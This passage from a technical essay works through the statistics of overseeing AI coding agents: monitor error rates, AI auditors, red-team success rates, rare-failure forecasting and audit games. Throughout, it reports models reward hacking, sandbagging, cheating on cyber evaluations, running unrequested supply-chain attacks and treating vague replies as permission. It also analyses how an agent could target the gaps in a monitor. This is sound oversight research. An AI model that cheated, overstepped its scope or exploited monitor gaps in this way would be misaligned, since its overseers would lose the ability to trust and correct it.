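An overseer who went by AUC would choose monitor A, and the agent would then gain by violating every time. Monitor A would be better if the overseer could read a thousand changes a month.

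The 48% holds only if the agent doesn't choose which kinds of violation to commit. An agent that knows about monitor B would commit only the four kinds that B cannot detect. Averages over kinds of violation hide such gaps. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of detectors for shortcuts in AI-written code, one detector caught 92% of shortcuts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 71% on tasks where the model could edit the tests. If the agent can pick its task, the company should plan for a detection rate of 71%.

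Some other summary measures also leave out the base rate. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, multiplies the share of violations caught by the share of harmless cases correctly passed. A monitor that catches 95% of violations with 1% false alarms scores 0.94, and so does one that catches 99% with 5% false alarms. The second would give the company about 500 false flags a month instead of 100. The paper uses the measure to compare how visible misbehaviour is across models, which is reasonable, but an overseer can't use it to work out how many people to hire.

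### AI auditors reading agent logs

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) tested whether AI models could find misbehaviour that people had already labelled in logs from METR's collection. Hall and Thompson used GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept close to METR's original instructions so that the results would be comparable. Two further models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the logs.

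With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% on sandbagging, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would mean that about 3% of logs contained reward hacking. At the software company's rate of 0.1%, the same auditor would raise about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

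The 98% should be treated with some caution. METR found GPT-5 to be the best monitor on the same collection, yet its best monitors caught only 87% of reward hacking at the same false-alarm rate. Chance could account for part of the gap, since METR found only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and called its estimates noisy. The two teams may also have used different logs, because METR published only 7,179 of them. The sandbagging figures are weaker evidence about natural behaviour because, in most of those cases, researchers told a model to underperform and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. METR warns that the results are often obvious.

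Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every violation, but are extremely useful for estimating how common violations are. The second claim needs a condition. To estimate the violation rate v from the share of actions flagged, s, an overseer has to subtract the false alarms:

v = (s − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose the auditor catches 98% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which the overseer believes is 4%. If the true violation rate is 3%, the overseer estimates 4%, which is tolerable. If the true rate is 0.1%, the overseer estimates 1.2%, about twelve times the true rate. The method works for common violations, but it can't reliably measure rare ones unless people check the flags, because a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can be larger than the violation rate itself.

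### Measuring false alarms and misses

The company can measure false alarms by running the monitor on a month of ordinary changes and counting the flags. In the example, it would find 109, or 1.09% of all changes. Even if it assumed every flag was false, it would overstate the true rate of 1% by less than 0.1 percentage points. Having people review the flagged changes removes most of that error.

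Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate requires ordinary work that includes honest failures. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for agents that honestly failed at a task and agents that honestly succeeded, because a clumsy failure can look like cheating. Suppose 5% of a company's code changes are honest failures, and the monitor flags 10% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is then about 1%, twice what the company would have expected if it had tested the monitor only on finished, working code.

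Misses are much harder to measure because the monitor doesn't flag them for review. In the example, the monitor misses one violation every two months, among some 20,000 unflagged changes. If the company spent all 50 of its monthly reviews on unflagged changes, it would take about 33 years to find one miss, even if reviewers never overlooked anything.

The alternative is to test the monitor on known violations. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a detector for agents that report an answer without doing the work. The researchers read all 63 flags it raised on two of the models and found every one correct. This check could not measure missed violations, so they took runs the detector had cleared and inserted the correct answer with no work behind it. The detector flagged 36 of these 38 runs. It also flagged 2 of 45 runs in which code had legitimately produced the answer.

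A miss rate measured on invented violations depends on who invented them. Violations found in real use are more realistic, but they exclude any that nobody noticed. People do sometimes notice what a monitor has missed. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of sessions in which its researchers noticed the model underperforming but its monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. Heavier auditing may also make the known cases less representative. In an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, described in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, stronger inspection deters some agents, but those that still violate put more effort into hiding it. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a judge reading one log at a time misses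 failures that only become visible across several, so planting violations in single logs can't measure how often those failures are missed. Neither error rate covers activity that the monitor never sees.

A monitor may also give no verdict, either because it refuses to score an action, as two of Hall and Thompson's models did, or because it fails to return an answer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* keeps runs without a verdict in the total. For one model, Gemini, this leaves the rate of cheating anywhere between 25.8% and 54.6%. The company would have to send its unscored changes to reviewers, which uses up the budget, or let them through and count any violations among them as misses.

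### How many cases the estimates need

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For 36 catches out of 38, the interval runs from 82% to 99%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 18%. For 2 false alarms out of 45, it runs from 0.5% to 15%, which at the company would mean between 50 and 1,500 false flags a month.

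The company can easily get more harmless cases. It needs about 9,500 harmless changes, slightly less than a month's work, to estimate a false-alarm rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. Estimating a miss rate near 5% to within 2 points requires about 460 violations. At ten violations a month, collecting that many would take nearly four years, even if the company found every one.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If 500 planted violations are variations on ten ideas, the company learns little more from them than it would from ten violations, one for each idea. *HACKTRACE* guarded against this in its label check by taking at most two runs per problem from each category.

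Wrong labels distort the measured false-alarm rate however large the sample is. METR presumed 8,229 runs in its collection harmless without reading them, and it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor tested on these runs would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, so METR tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed. Much smaller labeling errors matter at the company's threshold. A monitor that catches 95% of violations and has a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1.4% if 1% of the supposedly harmless test cases are really violations.

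Some labels are disputed because people disagree about what counts as a violation. The software researcher Chetan Arora argues in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. In *HACKTRACE*, an outside annotator labelled 305 runs without seeing the AI judge's labels and disagreed with it on 9. Only two of these were plain mistakes by the judge, while five depended on whether certain edits to a test file counted as shortcuts and two were borderline. Zhang's AI judges could mark a case as a "tough call", which at least shows how much of a measured rate depends on such decisions.

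### Reviewers who tire or disagree

So far the company's audit accuracy has stayed at 80% no matter how many changes its reviewers read. Real reviewers would probably become less accurate as they read more. Srikumar and Nguyen describe overworked security analysts who routinely miss critical signals. Having the company's engineers read all 109 flagged changes instead of 50 would catch more violations only if their accuracy stayed above 37%.

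Reviewers can also be too ready to accept the agent's account. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, whose analysis Help Net Security describes, note that an agent's code arrives with the agent's own explanation, and that even a sharp reviewer tends to go along with it. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it used AI to read about 1,300 logs, which cost roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading. The company could test for this by giving some reviewers the code without the explanation.

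Agreement between reviewers is a poor measure of their accuracy when violations are rare. Two people who each flagged 1% of changes at random would agree on 98% of them. A better test is to add known violations to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch, though this uses up reviews.

While most flags go unread, having two people read each change lowers the chance of detecting a violation. Two reviewers with 80% accuracy would together recognise 96% of the violations they read if they make different mistakes. But the company could then read only 25 flagged changes a month, so its detection probability would fall from 35% to 21%, barely enough to deter the agent.

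Some evidence suggests that human reviewers are worth their cost when they read the right things. In an Anthropic experiment, an automated auditor working alone exposed only one of three models that were deliberately committing sabotage. A person who read some of the highest-scoring logs supplied what was needed to catch the other two. Reviews can also come too late. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and OpenAI monitor internal coding agents after a session ends, and that the risk score can arrive when the code is already in use. The audit game assumes that catching a violation prevents the loss, but a late review may only reveal it.

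## Attack success as an estimate from a finite red team

A red team tests the monitor, the reviewers and the release process together. If 90 of its 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 45%, but only for the attacks the team tried. The worst-case game assumes that the adversary uses the best attack available to it, which may succeed more often.

### The best attack found and the best attack available

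Let S* be the success rate of the best strategy open to the agent, and S the success rate of the best one the red team found. If the agent could do anything the red team did, S can't exceed S*, so the search gives a lower bound on S*. More searching can only raise that bound. The search gives an upper bound only if the team has tried every strategy open to the agent.

This problem also arises with image classifiers. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) studied defences against small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Nobody could compute the true worst case, so the inventors of each defence had measured its accuracy against particular attacks. Ordinary test error is right on average, but these measurements are biased in the defence's favour. When Uesato and colleagues searched harder for successful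 attacks, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% and another's from 75% to 0%, while a third's, at 47%, barely changed. Because the gap varies so much between defences, an overseer can't remove the bias by applying the same correction to every estimate.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have found a weakness if there had been one. The software company could test this by weakening its monitor in a known way and counting how many red teams find the weakness.

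How much the gap matters depends on the game. In the deterrence example, the agent refrains if the detection probability is above 20%. If the company catches every failed attempt, the agent refrains as long as S* is below 80%, so S* can be well above the measured 45% without changing the agent's choice. In the worst-case game, any gap matters, because the company's expected loss rises in proportion to S*. If the best attack succeeds 90% of the time, the loss is twice what the company predicted.

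The 45% is an average over all 200 attempts, not the success rate of the best attack found. Suppose the red team tried ten strategies 20 times each. An agent that knew which one worked best would use only that one, so the company should look at the best strategy's rate. But the highest observed rate is usually due partly to luck. If all ten strategies really succeeded 45% of the time, the best-looking one would show about 62% on average. The company can correct for this by running that strategy again on fresh attempts and reporting only the second result, which is still a lower bound on S*. Without the rerun, picking the best-looking strategy pushes the estimate up and the limited search pushes it down, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

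### Three hundred attempts without a success

Suppose the company improves its defences and a red team then fails in all 300 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a success rate much above 1% would very probably have produced at least one success. After n attempts without a success, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for p is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

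Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any report of zero events, how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. For a red team, the equivalent questions are whether the scorers would have recognised a success and how hard the attackers tried.

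The 1% limit applies only to attempts produced in the same way as the 300, by similar people with similar tools, time and knowledge of the monitor. This restriction matters more for red teams than for drug trials because an adversary looks for the attack most likely to work, while a patient isn't trying to have side effects.

Even when the limit applies, a 1% success rate may be too high. An agent that makes ten attempts a month, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A red team that made 300 attempts at this success rate would see no successes 74% of the time. It would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

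Whether the agent gets 1,000 attempts depends on whether the company notices its failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, the company catches it with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. If the company withdraws the agent the first time it catches an attempt, the agent's chance of succeeding before then is s/(s + c). With s at 0.1%, that chance is about 0.2% if c is 50% and about 9% if c is 1%. A red team should therefore record how many of its failed attempts the company noticed.

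### Attempts that share a team or a task

These formulas are also valid only if the attempts are independent, but attempts by one team share ideas and mistakes, and a task's difficulty affects every attempt on it. If three people made the 300 attempts, each repeating a single idea that either always works or always fails, the upper limit on the share of ideas that work would be 63%, not 1%.

The dependence is usually weaker than this, but it can still be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related test items. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

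If each team makes k attempts and the correlation between two attempts by the same team is ρ, a standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is

total attempts / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Suppose five teams made the company's 200 attempts, 40 each, with a within-team correlation ρ of 0.2. The 200 attempts would then give about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval around the 45% success rate would widen from 38–52% to roughly 25–65%. Even this interval is optimistic, because five teams are too few to estimate ρ well. Spread over 20 teams, the same 200 attempts would give about as much information as 71 independent ones. But if all 20 teams worked on the same few tasks, the company would still know little about how attacks fare on other tasks.

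### How success grows with effort

A single success rate also doesn't show how much effort the red team made, so plotting success against effort is more informative. The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts at each task. On one task with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 quickly. The average of this chance over many tasks rises much more slowly.

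In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts by language models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get AI models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across tasks usually followed a power law instead. If the average chance of at least one success in k attempts is the success rate, its negative logarithm was proportional to k⁻ᵇ, where b is a constant. A small share of tasks with very low success rates produces this pattern, because they account for most of the remaining failures once the easier tasks have succeeded.

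For example, suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of the tasks, 1% of the time on another 30%, and 0.1% of the time on the remaining 20%. The average success rate for a single attempt is about 5%.

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks with at least one success | Share if every task had the same 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 36% | 42% |
| 100 | 71% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 100% |

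A company that knew only the average attack success rate would expect 100 attempts per task to break nearly every task. It might then assume that the 29% of tasks left unbroken were secure, although another 900 attempts on each would break three-quarters of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast such curves by first estimating how success rates vary across tasks, allowing for tasks on which no attempt has succeeded yet. On simulated data with a known exponent b, this reduced the relative error in b about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the average success rates. The power law doesn't always hold. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no hard cases to slow the rise in the average success rate.

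These curves describe repeated use of a fixed method, but red-team members also learn, so their success rate can stay flat for weeks and then jump when somebody has a new idea. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing left to find. The company should also record hours and computing costs, because 100 attempts by a script and 100 by an experienced engineer take very different amounts of effort.

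### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures among tens of thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred. The method relies on the randomness in a language model's outputs, which means that a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Each query therefore has its own probability p of producing a harmful answer. These probabilities contain information about risk even if no harmful answer appeared in the test.

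The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, allows three shapes for the upper tail of these scores, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

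Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have a p of at least 0.1%, and the single worst query has a p of 1%. A tenfold increase in rarity therefore reduces −log p from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its value. If the next two tenfold increases have the same effect, −log p falls to 3.07 and then to 2.05. The worst query is then forecast to have a p of 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

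Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did worse, with a typical error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

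Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it is far lower than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the typical error was a factor of only 1.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast which instructions to an AI assistant would make it choose options such as avoiding shutdown. The average error in the worst-case probability was 5 percentage points. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks.

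Estimating p by sampling directly from the model takes many samples when p is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, need fewer because they use importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, and correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a particular answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence in the copy's samples counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

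Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording poorly predicts results for others. They used 30% of 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among the rest, and reported that the forecasts were reliable. But all the rewordings came from 309 original requests. If versions of the same request were in both groups, the forecasts were easier to make than forecasts for unfamiliar requests would be.

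Extreme-value forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and their tests extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. The software company could use the method to forecast how often its agent will misbehave over a year of ordinary work, or what the same red team would achieve with 100 times as many attempts. The company couldn't use it to estimate S*, because more draws from the red team's existing strategies would not produce a better strategy.

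The same limit applies to any probability estimated by a search. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that automated red teaming finds extreme failures by shifting towards prompts that cause them, so it can't show how probable those failures are. They instead fix a distribution of prompts in advance and estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. If 10% of prompts reach the first level of severity, 10% of those reach the second, 10% of those the third and 20% of those the target, the target's probability is 0.02%. The estimates varied substantially with the chosen distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

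### When a test case can stand in for real misconduct

How a red team produces its test cases can matter more than how many it produces. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (November 2026) that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how the test cases were produced.

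If the software company used this monitor and reviewed every flag without error, its detection probability would be between 77% and more than 99%. The whole range is far above the 20% that deters the agent in the example. In the worst-case game, however, an adversary that made ten attempts a month would succeed more than twice a month if the detection probability were 77%, and less than once in ten months if it were above 99%.

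Running more tests of the same kinds wouldn't show which end is closer to the truth. Griffin and colleagues argue that using such a miss rate as evidence about deployment requires a separate argument for why the test cases are informative. They consider how to make that argument convincingly an open problem.

One could argue that the test cases are a fair sample of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Where a rate had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly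 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused failures before, were right 54% of the time on the same categories.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although it usually did better where rates had changed. Its worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, and Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. Realism also makes a test harder to recognise. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

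This kind of evidence is much harder to get for rare, deliberate misconduct. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues also used the same automated graders before and after release, so the two rates could agree even if both missed misconduct that the graders don't recognise.

An overseer could argue instead that the test cases are at least as hard to catch as real misconduct would be. This is plausible if the red team has more time than the agent, knows more about the monitor and is at least as skilled. A low attack success rate would then be reassuring. But the software company's agent programs better than most of its colleagues, and the argument gets weaker as the agent improves. Even if the argument holds, the red team's success rate is only a cautious upper limit, and a company that used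 it to predict how many violations will get through would predict too many.

The most specific argument that test results carry over to real misconduct is that the monitor catches the test cases for reasons that would also apply to real cases. The result will probably carry over if the monitor flags a change because the code opens customer records to outsiders, but it may not if the monitor flags the change because the red team's explanation sounds odd. The company can check by attaching the same explanation to harmless code and seeing whether the monitor flags that too, though only for the kinds of violation it has thought to test.

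## How the overseen party chooses: perfect rationality and observed behaviour

A red team violates because it is instructed to, whereas the agent in the audit game chooses whether to violate. If the agent is perfectly rational, it always violates when the detection probability is below 20% and never when it is above. People respond to inspection more gradually, and some AI models seem to respond to it very little. The audit budget a company needs depends heavily on which of these descriptions fits its agent.

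### What a best response requires

The agent first has to know its chance of being caught under the company's policy, and it chooses based on what it believes that chance to be. If the true detection probability is 25% but the agent believes it is 15%, the agent violates. A language model has no memory of past audits unless somebody shows it the records or trains it on them, so its belief may come from what it has learned about how software companies usually work.

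The agent then has to compare payoffs. This is fairly easy under random audits, where a violation in the example has an expected payoff of U = 1 − 5qr and harmless work has a payoff of 0. It is much harder when a monitor allocates the 50 reviews, because the agent has to predict how suspicious each possible violation would look.

Finally, the agent has to act on the answer every time, however small the advantage. A perfectly rational agent with a strict preference would make the same choice whenever the situation was the same, even across the thousands of sessions the company may run, but a language model's output is partly random.

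### Choosing the better option most of the time

Quantal response relaxes the last of these requirements. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λU), where U is the option's expected payoff and λ measures how strongly the player responds to differences in payoff. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes the two extremes. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows without limit its choice approaches the best response. When λ is positive, the player makes mistakes that lose a lot of expected payoff less often than mistakes that lose a little.

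The agent has only two options, and harmless work is worth 0, so the probability of a violation is

v = exp(λU) / (exp(λU) + 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λU)).

When the company audits 25% of changes with 80% accuracy, U is 0. A perfectly rational agent is indifferent between complying and violating, and the equilibrium with commitment assumes that it complies. Quantal response predicts that it violates half the time, whatever λ is. To hold violations to 1% when λ is 5, the company needs U = −0.92, which means auditing about 48% of changes.

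| λ | Violation rate when 48% of changes are audited | Audit share that holds violations to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | Not achievable |
| 2 | 14% | 82% |
| 5 | 1% | 48% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 31% |
| Perfect rationality | Zero | Just over 25% |

These values of λ are relative to the agent's gain of 1. At λ = 1, the company can't get violations down to 1% by auditing, because the rate is still 4.7% even if it reviews every change.

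The two models therefore lead to very different audit budgets, and wrongly assuming perfect rationality costs the company far more than wrongly assuming quantal response. Suppose the company assumes perfect rationality and audits 26% of changes. If the agent instead follows quantal response with λ = 5, it violates 45% of the time, and the company's expected cost per change is about 36 instead of 0.26. If the company audits 48% and the agent turns out to be perfectly rational, the company wastes about 0.22 per change. A company that knew λ was 5 and wanted the lowest total cost would audit even more, about 60%, because an undetected violation costs it a hundred times as much as an audit.

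The same applies to the company's 50 ranked reviews. They gave a detection probability of 40%, twice what is needed to deter a perfectly rational agent. At λ = 5, the agent would still commit violations in 0.67% of its changes, or 67 a month, and 40 of them would go undetected.

Departures from perfect rationality can also make deterrence easier. Yang and colleagues tested models based on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people overestimate small probabilities and, with typical parameter values, feel losses a little more than twice as strongly as equal gains. With those values, the agent would treat a penalty of 4 as a loss of about 7.6. Even if it judged probabilities correctly, a 12% chance of detection would deter it, and the company would need to audit only about 15% of changes. There is no particular reason to expect a language model to share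 these human tendencies, although it learned from human writing.

### People in inspection games

Yang and colleagues recruited people online for a game called "The Guards and The Treasure", modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Each player chose one of eight gates to open while guards protected three of them. The screen showed the probability that each gate was guarded, the reward for opening it if it was unguarded and the penalty if it was guarded. In one example, a gate had a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so opening it was worth 1.51 on average.

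The players therefore knew the policy and the payoffs, which is more than the software company's agent may know. Even so, the new models fitted their choices better than perfect rationality did. Defence plans that allowed for quantal response also earned more than plans from Cobra, the previous leading method for handling imperfectly rational attackers. In further experiments, Yang and colleagues improved the plans again in some situations by assuming that attackers are especially drawn to the least-guarded target. For the software company, this would mean adding some reviews of whichever kind of change it checks least.

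These players chose only where to attack. Inspection-game experiments test whether people choose to offend at all, usually by having some people decide whether to offend and others decide whether to pay for an inspection. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Rauhut varied the severity of the punishment. Inspectors inspected less when punishment was harsher, as the equilibrium predicts. But offending also fell, whereas in the equilibrium it stays the same.

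*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for offenders with bonuses for people found complying when inspected. In its game, the equilibrium predicts that fines reduce offending and bonuses increase it. Fines did deter people, but the effect of bonuses was much weaker than predicted. So the equilibrium correctly predicted the direction of some effects in both experiments, but a company that relied on it for the size of an effect could be badly wrong.

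Quantal response can explain Rauhut's pattern, but only if the inspector is imprecise too. Suppose the agent has λ = 5 and the company, which hasn't committed to a policy, always takes its own better option. The company then audits part of the time only if it is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, which still requires a violation rate of exactly 1.25%. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 cuts audits from 47% to 23% and leaves the violation rate unchanged. If the company also follows quantal response, with a λ of 1 relative to its audit cost of 1, each side responds noisily to the other's actual rate, and the result is called a quantal response equilibrium.

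| | Audit share | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 4 | 47% | 1.1% |
| Penalty of 9 | 29% | 0.13% |

The audit rate and the violation rate both fall, as in the laboratory. The company does not fully cut back its audits when violations become rare, so the higher penalty still reduces violations somewhat. Yang and colleagues model noise only on the attacker's side, on the grounds that a computer works out the defender's plan. That assumption fits an airport with scheduling software better than a company whose engineers skip reviews when they are busy.

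### What AI models do unasked

Testers can count how often an AI model breaks rules without being told to, although they cannot learn its λ by asking it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such counts in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system while staying within stated limits. AISI defined cheating as a forbidden or out-of-scope action taken as a shortcut to the goal. An automated monitor searched the records for cheating, and AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

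All five models cheated in some of their runs. Each model had 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model. In September AISI ran a different test, counting how often OpenAI's models completed an unrequested attack on simulated software outside the scope of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports those rates.

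| Model | Runs with attempted cheating (July) | Runs with the completed harmful action (September) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% |

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods matter a good deal. With only five models, it could easily have missed a moderate link. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, since their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (11.3% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and 5.7% to 10.6% for Mythos Preview). The order of the models in between could be due to chance. The intervals are too narrow if many runs repeated the same tasks.

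The September figures count completed actions, so they reflect both a model's willingness and its skill. Astra is much more skilful than Sol, the other model with a non-zero rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that when AISI later told models to break into a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol failed in every one. Some of the gap between Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% may therefore come from attempts that Sol couldn't finish. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI also saw Astra engage in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the other two models.

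Other tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Even in that simulation, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. No single number seems to describe Astra's propensity to misbehave, because its rate depends on the kind of violation and the setting. Both the ranking and the order of magnitude can change from one test to the next.

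### What such rates can calibrate

A company whose agent does work resembling AISI's tests can use the July rates directly as a starting estimate of v, such as when working out how many reviewers it needs. It can also use them to compare models on that kind of work. The rates are much less useful for setting the agent's payoffs or λ.

GPT-5.4's 14.1% violation rate implies that λU is about −1.8. That fits either an agent with λ = 5 that believes its chance of detection is 27% or an agent with λ = 1 that believes it is 56%. If the chance of detection halved and the agents knew it, the first would violate 83% of the time and the second 40%. AISI compared models without varying the chance of detection, so the July data fit both agents equally well.

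Cheating rates between 0 and 100% also do not show that a model follows quantal response. A perfectly rational agent would cheat in 14% of runs if cheating had the higher expected utility on 14% of the tasks. To distinguish the two, testers would have to repeat each task many times and check whether the model always made the same choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* reaches a similar but more general conclusion. It derives what an observer can infer about an agent known only to be competent, and its results bound what the agent will do in new settings but do not predict it exactly.

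These models also may not have been choosing between compliance and violation as the game defines them. When asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. In the September tests, Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An agent that believes it has permission has no reason to weigh the chance of getting caught. A clearer reply might reduce Astra's violation rate more than extra audits would, although it occasionally completed the attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the scope explicitly.

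The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they respond to incentives. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. A model could respond to incentives without writing anything down, just as a driver slows near a police car without doing a calculation.

The better evidence comes from changing the incentives and watching whether behaviour changes. *Propensity Inference* did this with 628,653 samples from 23 models. Its statistical model is a logistic regression, in which the probability of an unsanctioned action is

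1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)).

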